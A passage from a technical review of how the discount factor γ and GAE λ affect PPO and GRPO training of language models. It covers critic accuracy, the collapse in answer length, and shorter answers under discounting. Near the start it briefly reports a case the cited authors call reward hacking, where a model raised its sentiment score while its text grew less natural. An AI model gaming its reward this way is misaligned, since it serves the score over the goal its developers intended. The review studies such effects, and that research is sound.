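At γ = 0.5 the models learned almost nothing about sentiment, as expected when only the last few tokens get a useful share of the reward. Between γ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the sentiment scores differ by no more than the variation between runs, but the perplexities differ by much more than that. Ramamurthy and colleagues call the PPO result at γ = 1 reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score while doing worse on what the score was supposed to measure. They conclude only that a discount is "at least sometimes more effective" for generating language.

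The text was more natural at γ = 0.95 than at γ = 1, but the discount may not be the best explanation. At γ = 0.95, only 9% of the sentiment score counts towards the return of the first of 48 tokens, while the penalty for that token's own drift counts in full. Lowering γ therefore strengthens the drift penalty relative to the reward, most of all at the start of the text. Training adjusted the penalty towards a target level of drift, which may have offset some of this effect. When the researchers removed the penalty from PPO altogether, perplexity rose to 41.9, close to the 41.0 they got with γ = 1. A stronger penalty at γ = 1 might have kept the text just as natural as lowering γ did. Varying γ and the penalty independently would separate the two explanations.

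The exact value of γ is also uncertain. The main text gives 0.95 as the standard value, but the list of settings for this task gives 0.99, and the advantage formula in the appendix omits γ. A PPO run with γ = 1 has the same objective as a bandit, but it isn't truly a bandit because a critic still gives each token its own advantage.

Every continuation in the experiment had 48 tokens, which made the comparison cleaner but left untested one of the main objections to discounting, that it favors short answers. The task also allows more recovery from a weak start than a proof does, since a review that starts neutrally can still end with praise, but a wrong first step can invalidate the rest of a proof. It would therefore be a mistake to use the same gamma of 0.95 for a reasoning model.

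### Later exceptions

Some later work took its value of gamma from RL4LMs. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* cites RL4LMs for its choice of 0.95 and repeats the reason that smaller rewards on early tokens make training more stable. Because the paper borrows the setting, it adds little evidence for it.

The self-feedback recipe compares values of γ. With Gemma 2 and PPO, γ = 0.98 gave 88.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and γ = 1 gave 87.1%. On MultiArith, an easier set, they gave 98.8% and 98.5%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the gap is about 13 questions and could easily be due to chance. Although γ = 0.98 has an effective horizon of only 50 tokens, it did not visibly reduce accuracy on problems that take a short paragraph to solve.

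*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discount to favor shorter reasoning. Accuracy can still be defined with γ = 1, so the discount is not meant as a better way to estimate an undiscounted goal.

The case for γ = 1 is weakest for agents. Lambert sees no justification for discounting the tokens of an answer, but expects that discounting may matter again when models call tools, run code and browse the web, because these are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. The recipe for the code-writing agent in the table fits this reasoning, since it applies the discount only between turns.

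## Experiments on learned value functions in long answers

In 2025, several groups used PPO with γ = 1 to train models on answers of thousands of tokens, which requires a critic that can predict the chance of success at every token. PPO failed badly for some groups and worked well for others. Much of the difference is due to λ, the setting in generalised advantage estimation (GAE) that determines how much PPO relies on the critic instead of the observed reward.

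### How λ brings decay back

Even at γ = 1, the final reward has a weight of only λ^k for a token k steps before it. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that at the usual λ of 0.95, this weight falls to about 0.006 after 100 steps.

PPO uses λ in two places. One is the advantage that updates the policy. The other is the target that the critic learns to predict, which is the advantage estimate plus the critic's current prediction. With a terminal reward R arriving k steps after token t, the target works out as

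target = λ^k R + (1−λ) [ V(s_(t+1)) + λ V(s_(t+2)) + … + λ^(k−1) V(s_(t+k)) ]

λ shifts weight from the observed reward to the critic's own later predictions. The weights add up to 1, so this doesn't shrink the target as a discount would. At 100 tokens from the end, the reward makes up 0.6% of the target and the critic's predictions make up the rest.

The correct V is the same for every λ, but the critic learns it more slowly when λ is low. If the critic learned each position separately, each round of training would move information about the outcome back by about 20 tokens on average. An answer of 10,000 tokens would need about 500 rounds, and the policy would keep changing during them. A neural network generalises between positions, so the delay is shorter in practice, but predictions at early tokens can still go a long time without much correction from real outcomes. At λ = 1, the target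 is R at every token.

### VC-PPO and the collapse in length

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance ran ordinary PPO on long maths answers. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on dozens of examples of the required format, then trained it mainly on past AIME problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with no drift penalty. Following common RLHF practice, they set λ to 0.95 and started the critic as a copy of a reward model. As soon as training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on the test problems fell.

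The checker read only the final answer, not the reasoning, so the reward did not favour short answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they were more positive for earlier tokens. They trace this to the reward model, which was trained only to score complete answers and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic copied from it therefore predicts a low value near the start and a higher one later, even if the chance of success has not changed. PPO treats each rise as evidence that the latest token was a good choice.

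This effect can produce a spurious signal as strong as the real one from the final reward. Suppose the true value is constant, but the critic's prediction climbs by 1 over the first 1,000 tokens. Each temporal-difference error is then +0.001, and at λ = 0.95 each of these tokens gets an advantage of about +0.02, for a total of about 20. The final reward contributes the same total when the critic's last prediction is wrong by 1.

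The argument is least explicit about how this bias leads to short answers, since making early tokens more probable doesn't by itself end an answer sooner. A plausible explanation is that training strengthens a model's typical early behavior relative to later behavior, such as checking its work or trying again. The better evidence for the link is that the collapse disappeared once the researchers corrected the critic.

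Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. The first is to pretrain the critic. A fixed policy generates answers, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards with λ = 1 until its error is low. The error fell quickly at first, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and then more slowly as it learned which tokens were promising. The slow phase seems to matter, because AIME accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% with 100. Accuracy was 25.1% with 150 steps of pretraining, which they suggest may be due to overfitting.

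The other change is to set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. The critic fits its predictions by regression, which averages out noise over many answers, whereas noise in the advantages goes straight into the policy update. The two settings can differ because V doesn't depend on λ. When the λ used for the advantages is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions can bias the policy gradient, contrary to Yuan and colleagues' claim that any value function can be used without adding bias. Their derivation removes the prediction at the current token, which is a harmless baseline, but the predictions at later tokens remain, and errors in those cause the bias.

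The main comparison used a context of 8,000 tokens. The scores are the average accuracy of a single answer on AIME.

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The researchers also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Policy's λ | Tokens the advantage covers | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) |
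|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 | 34.3 | 48.1 |
| 0.95 | about 20 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 41.9 | 48.3 |
| 1.0 | the rest of the answer | 29.4 | 46.9 |

The AIME and GPQA scores for λ = 1 are identical to those for "VC-PPO without separate λ", so these are probably the same run, with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If so, the 12-point gap shows that lowering the policy's λ helped, but not that the critic needs λ = 1. Testing that would require a run with a pretrained critic and λ = 0.95 for both the critic and the policy.

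The sweep also gives indirect evidence that the pretrained critic tracked progress within answers to some extent. At λ = 0.95, all but the last few dozen tokens depend on the critic for a useful signal, yet the policy reached 41.3%. This inference fails if those last tokens account for the whole improvement.

### VAPO and a λ that depends on length

*VAPO* came from the same company a month later. It keeps both changes from VC-PPO and makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of each answer:

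λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

This gives λ = 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. These values are meant to make the advantage cover about 5% of the answer, whatever its length. With a fixed λ, the advantage depends too much on the critic in long answers and is too noisy in short ones.

The formula slows the decay considerably but does not remove it. Since 1/α is 20, the final reward has a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, at the first token of any long answer. VAPO therefore still depends on the critic for most of the answer.

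Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with γ = 1 and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. They then removed each of the seven changes to PPO in turn.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the raised upper clipping limit | 46 |
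| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The three largest drops come from removing changes that concern the critic or λ. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60 to 61, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of 15 points or more. The drops don't measure each change's share of the improvement, because they add up to 123 points and the whole gain over ordinary PPO is 55. The changes must therefore depend on one another.

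Yue and colleagues attribute the 27-point drop without separate λ values for the policy and critic to the reward decaying on its way back through the answer. This implies that the critic's λ was below 1 in that run, so the run provides the comparison that VC-PPO seems to lack. The 15-point drop without length-dependent λ is harder to reconcile with VC-PPO, where policy λ values of 0.95 and 0.99 did equally well. Longer answers may explain the difference, since VC-PPO's sweep had a limit of 8,000 tokens.

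### Reports that λ = 1 works best

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a simpler solution in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters using ordinary PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 1 throughout. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no drift penalty. With λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable. In a test on a Llama 3.1 model, λ = 1 without a drift penalty was again the most stable combination. The paper presents both comparisons as training curves, so the difference in final accuracy is unknown.

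Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, which used the same base, scored 47.0% after ten times as many training steps. VC-PPO reached 48.8% in its longer runs, with a context of 16,000 tokens. The training data differ, but λ = 1 evidently doesn't prevent a model from reaching this level.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, compares PPO and GRPO in its supplement. The team trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, on the MATH problem set. With λ = 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it came close. The supplement again shows the scores only as curves.

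These results conflict with VC-PPO less than they seem to. All the groups found that ordinary PPO with λ = 0.95 did badly, and nobody reports a benefit from training the critic with λ below 1. The groups differ on the policy's λ, where VC-PPO did better with 0.95 or 0.99 than with 1.

The most likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues pretrained their critic before updating the policy, while Hu and colleagues trained the critic and policy together from the first step. A λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate. Hu and colleagues started their critic from the base language model with a random output layer, so it did not inherit a reward model's low scores for unfinished text, but its early predictions contained little information. Relying on those predictions at λ = 0.95 would do harm, whereas at λ = 1 the same errors affect only the baseline.

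Using one λ for both the critic's target and the policy's advantage may also contribute. If the code derives the critic's target from the advantage, as is usual, lowering λ weakens the critic's training and also changes the policy's update. This may not have happened in Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose published formula trains the critic on the full return at any λ. If the code followed that formula, λ = 0.95 did badly even with a good target for the critic, and the lack of pretraining becomes the stronger explanation.

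Batch size could also matter. Hu and colleagues made one policy update from each batch of 8,192 answers, while VAPO splits a batch of that size into 16 updates of 512 answers. Each of these smaller updates has about four times as much noise, which gives more reason to lower λ. None of these papers varied critic pretraining, batch size and the policy's λ together, so the explanations remain guesses.

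### Measuring the critic directly

Training results reveal only indirectly whether a critic is accurate. A direct test is to compare its predictions with Monte Carlo estimates.

*VinePPO* (2024) reports a test of this kind from before long reasoning models were common. VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with averages over fresh continuations and changes nothing else. The test counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The PPO critic's share of correct predictions started low and rose to 65% during training, while VinePPO's was between 70% and 90% throughout. The critic often gave high values to states from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to promising ones.

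In a harder test, the critic had to rank possible next steps from the same state. It performed near chance for most of training and improved only slightly. A critic that has learned how hard each problem is, but not which steps help, can do acceptably on the first test and still fail this one. This is a serious weakness when λ is below 1, because the advantages then depend on small differences between successive predictions.

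VinePPO's estimates became more accurate later in an answer, whereas the critic's became less accurate even though less of the answer remained to be predicted. The paper's hypothesis is that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

Chen and colleagues made similar measurements in 2026 for their benchmark of unfinished answers. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained a critic of the same size on answers the policy had already generated. On maths problems the critic had not seen, its mean absolute error was 0.169 with λ = 0.95 and 0.161 with λ = 1. Predicting the group's average reward, which GRPO uses, gave an error of 0.164. After the critic had trained on the test answers themselves, its errors fell only to 0.158 and 0.152, which fits its tendency to predict little more than the group average.

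The reference values are noisy, so even a perfect critic would show an error of up to about 0.09. The gaps between methods are therefore larger relative to the error a better critic could remove than they look, though they are still small for PPO.

Chen and colleagues propose two estimators that reuse the group of answers GRPO has already sampled for a prompt and need neither a critic nor extra continuations. Numca treats the numbers in a maths answer as milestones. If several answers have produced the same set of numbers so far, it puts them in the same state and averages their final rewards. If no other answer has produced the same set, the estimate is just that answer's own final reward.

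For each unfinished answer, Hista finds the unfinished answers to the same prompt with the most similar hidden states, the activations the language model computes while writing. It then averages those answers' final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. The table shows mean absolute errors for a 3-billion-parameter policy. The PPO critic had already trained on the test data, which gives it an advantage.

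| Estimator | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| 1 continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| 2 continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
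| 3 continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Hista is about as accurate as sampling two fresh continuations from each state, and sampling three is more accurate than every other method. But sampling three from each of just 20 points in a 10,000-token answer would take about 300,000 tokens, 30 times the length of the answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) also objects to the amount of computation VinePPO needs. The paper studies "value flattening" and distinguishes between a critic's ability to tell good answers from bad ones and its ability to follow changes in value within a single answer.

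The DeepSeek team suggests that long reasoning is especially hard to evaluate because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so a partial answer reveals little about the final reward. This makes V harder to learn, but it can also make V itself flatter. If a model usually catches its mistakes, a mistake lowers its chance of success only slightly, and a critic that predicts nearly the same value throughout an answer may be nearly right. But V was not entirely flat in the benchmark, where Hista and the fresh continuations detected real variation that the group average missed.

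These measurements are hard to reconcile with the success of VC-PPO at λ = 0.95, which should be impossible with a flat critic. The critics in VC-PPO and VAPO were much larger than the one in the 1.5-billion-parameter test, and they were pretrained in a separate stage. But neither paper checks its critic against fresh continuations, so it is unknown whether size, pretraining or something else made the difference.

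### How λ affects answer length

λ may also influence how long answers become. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of PPO that averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. Let T be the length of the answer and D the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. If the critic's predictions barely change between neighbouring tokens, the average loss of a long answer is roughly proportional to

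−D / (T(1−λ)) for λ below 1, and −D for λ = 1

If a wrong answer has D = −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer, the signs reverse and a shorter answer has a lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO with λ below 1 encourages long answers when the model mostly fails and short ones when it mostly succeeds. At λ = 1, the main term does not depend on length.

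With λ = 0.95, a result worse than the value function predicted penalises mainly the last 20 or so tokens, including the end marker, so PPO makes the model less likely to stop at that point. A better result than predicted makes it more likely to stop. Averaging over tokens adds to the pressure towards longer wrong answers by weakening the penalty on each of their tokens. These effects are more direct than that of a lower loss for long answers, which does not by itself make the model write them because PPO doesn't differentiate the loss with respect to length.

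The formula also leaves out an error term of up to ε/(1−λ), where ε is the largest change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. At 10,000 tokens with D = −0.5, the main term is certain to dominate only if ε is below 0.00005. When ε is larger, the theorem's prediction can be wrong, as in VC-PPO's failed runs. The model got most problems wrong, so the theorem predicts longer answers, but answer length collapsed as the critic's predictions drifted steadily upward.

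To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, and the loss fell as the answers grew longer. Since every possible answer seemed to earn the same reward, the true V was −0.5 everywhere and the true advantage of every token was 0. Any pressure towards longer answers must therefore have come from errors in the critic, which had not learned even a constant value. This supports their view that some growth in length is a by-product of the training algorithm rather than a sign of better reasoning.

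Their case against λ = 1 is weaker. They argue that errors in the critic then add up in proportion to the length of the answer, and they report that the computed returns grew out of control after about 100 steps on the four unsolvable problems. But at γ = 1 and λ = 1 the critic's target is R, which was fixed at −0.5, so it could not grow. Something else, such as a per-token penalty or a bug in the code, probably caused the growth. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained stably with λ = 1 on a far larger set of problems.

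Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model using PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 on eight maths problems that it could sometimes solve. Its average answer length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1% on a set of science and engineering questions, but fell by between one and three points on the three maths benchmarks. A model can therefore learn to write much shorter answers without a discount, so experiments need to hold λ constant before shorter answers can be attributed to one.

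### Keeping the critic or dropping it

How much a critic helps depends on how PPO uses it. At λ = 1, the critic supplies only a baseline. GRPO uses a group average as the baseline instead, which works about as well on Chen and colleagues' benchmark and doesn't require training a second network. Similarly, in DeepSeek's comparison, PPO needed tuning to approach GRPO's performance, and the team considers GRPO more practical for large models when resources are limited.

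A critic can help more when the policy's λ is below 1, because it then assigns different credit to different parts of an answer. The best results for this approach come from ByteDance. With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME against 38.9% for GRPO under the same settings, but on GPQA GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%. VAPO scored 60% on AIME against 50% for DAPO, a critic-free method, but VAPO also adds an imitation loss on correct answers, which accounted for about six points in the ablation. With a fixed λ, VAPO scored 45%, below DAPO. A critic seems worth using only after careful pretraining and with a suitable λ, and the evidence comes mainly from one base model and one competition.

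Fatemi and colleagues give another reason to keep a critic. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, only the drift penalty contributes to GRPO's update, and on the unsolvable problems this shortened answers to fewer than 80 tokens. PPO can still learn from a group of correct answers if its critic predicted that some would fail. The collapse in length is evidence against the drift penalty more than against GRPO, because without the penalty there would have been no update.

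Hista adds position-specific values to critic-free training. When Chen and colleagues used these values as baselines in DAPO, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points for five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For four Qwen3 models, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.3. Adding Hista to GSPO, which limits updates at the level of whole answers, lowered the average by 0.2 points. Hista's estimates are clearly more accurate than the group average, but the trained models improved only modestly, perhaps because a better baseline mainly reduces noise.

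## Experiments that lower gamma in single-answer reasoning

The PPO experiments on long answers varied λ and the critic but kept γ at 1. In 2025, two research groups lowered γ for models that answer one question at a time, and their results look contradictory. In one study, γ = 0.99 left the model less accurate than before reinforcement learning. In the other, a γ below 1 shortened answers by 13% to 43% with little or no loss of accuracy.

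### Separate discounts for correctness and repetition

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, by Yeo, Tong and colleagues, describes experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a stronger reasoning model. They then ran PPO with λ = 1 on the 7,500 MATH training problems, allowing up to 14,336 tokens per answer.

The reward had two parts. The correctness reward arrived at the end and depended on length. A correct answer earned between +2 (very short) and +1 (at the limit), and a wrong one between −10 (very short) and 0 (close to the limit). An answer that hit the limit earned −10. The repetition penalty subtracted 0.05 at every token in a repeated run of 40 tokens. Each part had its own discount factor in the advantage formula, γ_c for correctness and γ_p for repetition:

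A_t = Σ_l ( γ_c^l r^c_(t+l) + γ_p^l r^p_(t+l) ) − V(s_t)

The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks. TheoremQA contains university-level science and maths questions, and MMLU-Pro-1k is a sample of 1,000 exam questions from many subjects.

| γ_c (correctness) | γ_p (repetition) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
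| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With γ_p fixed at 0.99, each reduction in γ_c lowered accuracy on every benchmark. Accuracy also fell on all four benchmarks when γ_c was reduced from 1 to 0.999 with γ_p at 0.999, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At γ_c = 0.99, the model performed worse after training than before.

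The repetition penalty worked best with γ_p = 0.999, though the advantage over γ_p = 1 is small and AIME is an exception. Discounting probably helps because the penalty applies to particular tokens. If a model falls into a loop and repeats itself for 2,000 tokens, the penalties add up to −100. With γ_p = 1, the return of every token before the loop includes that full amount, even for thousands of tokens of sound reasoning. The critic's baseline removes the predictable part, but the rest is noise that can drown out a correctness reward of at most 2. With γ_p = 0.99, the penalty in the return is about −5 at the first repeated token and −0.0002 at a token 1,000 steps earlier.

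The middle value of γ_p, 0.999, beat 0.99 on all four benchmarks when γ_c was 1. A plausible explanation is that some loops have an earlier cause, such as an unproductive approach. With γ_p at 0.999, a loop still contributes about −16 to the return of a token 1,000 steps before it. But several of the gaps are small, and on MATH-500 the difference is one question.

### Short-term thinking

Correctness is different because it can depend on a choice made thousands of tokens before the end. At γ_c = 0.999, the return for a token 5,000 steps before the end includes less than 1% of the reward. At γ_c = 0.99, this is already the case 500 steps before the end.

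Yeo and colleagues noticed that a lower γ_c made the model switch approaches more often, which they measured by counting the word "alternatively". In one extract, the model works on a quadratic p for which p(p(x)) = x has four real solutions. Within a few sentences it considers whether the solutions are fixed points, whether p is a bijection and whether to solve for the roots directly, then calls the last idea complicated and looks for another. The researchers call this short-term thinking and suggest that intermediate steps towards the answer were undervalued because only the last few tokens received much reward.

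A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a careful approach has a 90% chance of success but needs 500 more tokens, while a guess has a 10% chance and needs 50. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ = 0.99, the careful approach has a value of 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 and the guess has a value of 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.06. The guess has about ten times the value, although it is one-ninth as likely to be right.

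However, the experiment used a different reward, which allows another explanation. At 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earned about 1.95 and a wrong one about −9.5, so the model needed to be more than 83% sure for an answer to have a positive expected reward. At 50% confidence, the expected reward is about −3.8. With γ = 0.99, writing another 69 tokens before answering halves this loss. The length-dependent reward by itself also favours waiting here, but by only about 0.015 over the same 69 tokens. Saying "alternatively" and starting again may therefore have been a way to postpone an expected penalty.

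Discounting also weakened the penalty for hitting the length limit. At γ_c = 0.99, the penalty affects little more than the last few hundred tokens. The results are good evidence against these values of γ for this reward, but they don't isolate the effect of γ when training with a plain reward of 1 or 0. Repeating the runs with that reward and reporting answer lengths for each γ_c would help separate the two explanations.

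### Blackwell optimality

The other study, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* by Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, proposes a very slight discount to break ties between equally accurate policies whose responses differ in length.

The theory uses a concept that David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ′ below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every γ from γ′ up to, but not including, 1. To see what this means for a model with a terminal reward of 1 or 0, let p be its success rate and T the length of an answer. The discounted objective is

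J = E[ γ^(T−1) · 1{correct} ] = p · E[ γ^(T−1) | correct ]

For γ close to 1, the power is almost linear: γ^n ≈ 1 − n(1−γ), with an error of at most n²(1−γ)²/2. If L is the mean length of the correct answers, then

J ≈ p ( 1 − (1−γ)(L−1) )

As γ approaches 1, the length term goes to zero, so any difference in the success rate p decides the comparison. If the success rates are equal, the shorter length L is preferred. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers on average.

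Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 1,000-token answers, and another is right 89% of the time with 500-token answers. They have the same value when

0.90 ( 1 − 999(1−γ) ) = 0.89 ( 1 − 499(1−γ) )

This gives 1−γ ≈ 0.01/455 ≈ 0.000022, so the break-even γ is about 0.99998. The more accurate policy has a higher discounted return than the shorter one only when γ is above this value. As a rule of thumb, ΔL extra tokens increase the discounted return only if they raise the success rate by a proportion greater than (1−γ)ΔL.

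Such a γ′ exists because, with a length limit of H tokens, the difference in J between two policies is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H−1, which changes sign only finitely many times. If there are finitely many policies, there is a last sign change somewhere below 1, and the ranking is fixed from there on. A language model has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but Ayoub and colleagues get a finite set of policies by assuming that the deployed model always picks its most probable token.

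They also prove a bound on how close γ must be to 1, but it is far too pessimistic to use. Even for a problem with ten states, a single starting point and deterministic transitions, it requires 1−γ to be below about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A language model has far more states, because every possible text is a separate state.

A simpler argument gives a usable threshold for 1−γ for the same kind of model, which always picks its most probable token. Such a model solves a whole number of n equally weighted questions, so two unequal success rates differ by at least 1/n. With a limit of H tokens, the discount can reduce a policy's score by at most (1−γ)(H−1). If 1−γ is below 1/(n(H−1)), a policy that solves more questions therefore always scores higher, even if it uses more tokens. For 7,500 questions and a limit of 1,536 tokens, this threshold is about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

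The theorem does not prove that a model's answers are longer than necessary. In the example above, the Blackwell optimal policy writes 1,000 tokens. If every extra stretch of reasoning makes a correct answer slightly more likely, the shortest policy with the highest accuracy may still write very long answers. How much a model can shorten its answers without losing accuracy is an empirical question.

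### Shorter answers at nearly the same accuracy

For training, Ayoub and colleagues gave each answer a single score:

R = γ^K r_correct + r_format

K is the number of reasoning tokens, r_correct is 1 or 0, and r_format rewards the required layout. The format reward is not discounted, and the tokens of the final answer do not count toward the discount. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or left zeros off long numbers.

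The experiments used GRPO to train four models, with a drift penalty to prevent a sudden collapse into very short answers. The reference model for the penalty was a recent copy of the policy, refreshed periodically, so the penalty limited the speed of change but not the total change. Because shorter answers provide fewer tokens to learn from, the number of answers per question was adjusted where necessary to give both versions similar amounts of data.

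| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy at γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy with discount (%) | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 217.6 | 170.1 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
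| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 | −14% |

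The reduction in length is convincing because it appears in all 12 comparisons. The gains in accuracy are much less convincing. AMC 2023, a competition test, is usually evaluated on 40 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 10 points corresponds to four problems. Its gain on AIME 2025 is less than two problems out of 30. Each score is an average over five runs, but the models always picked their most probable token, so repeated runs would give nearly the same answers and add little information. On the larger MINERVA and OLYMPIAD tests, accuracy changed by −1.2 to +1.4 points.

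The way the researchers chose γ also makes a loss of accuracy less likely to appear. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as with γ = 1, and reported the one with the shortest answers. This is a sensible way for a developer to choose γ, and the test questions were separate from the training questions. It shows that each model had a discount that did not reduce accuracy, but a developer who picks a value in advance may pick one that does.

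Ayoub and colleagues do not report which values of γ they selected for the results in the table, but they do report a sweep on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. The sweep set 1−γ to 0, 1 × 10⁻⁷, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the lowest γ was 0.9999995. Lower γ reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy.

It is surprising that such tiny discounts have any effect. At γ = 0.9999995, a correct 200-token answer scores 0.9999, and cutting it to 100 tokens raises the score by only 0.00005. The objective barely rewards shorter answers, so the training algorithm must be part of the explanation.

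### What division by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a tiny discount, as in the earlier example of 16 correct answers. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and has the same format reward, which then cancels. For γ near 1, the correctness score of answer i is about 1 − (1−γ)K_i. If K̄ is the mean number of reasoning tokens in the group and σ_K is their standard deviation, then

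score minus mean ≈ −(1−γ)(K_i − K̄)

standard deviation ≈ (1−γ) σ_K

advantage ≈ −(K_i − K̄) / σ_K

The factor 1−γ cancels, so an answer one standard deviation shorter than average gets an advantage of +1 whether γ is 0.9999 or 0.9999999. When γ is exactly 1, all the scores are equal and the advantages are 0. Even a tiny discount therefore creates a full-strength preference for short answers.

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the same discount hardly matters. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.43. At γ = 0.9999995, the advantages of two correct answers that differ in length by 100 tokens differ by about 0.0001, while those of a correct and a wrong answer differ by about 2.3. If all the answers are wrong, every correctness score is 0, so γ has no effect.

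The discount therefore acts mainly on questions that the model solves every time, where it can most safely write less. This helps explain why answers became much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Training on these questions can still affect answers to others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Phi-4 wrote 37% less on AIME 2025 even though it got more than 80% of the problems wrong.

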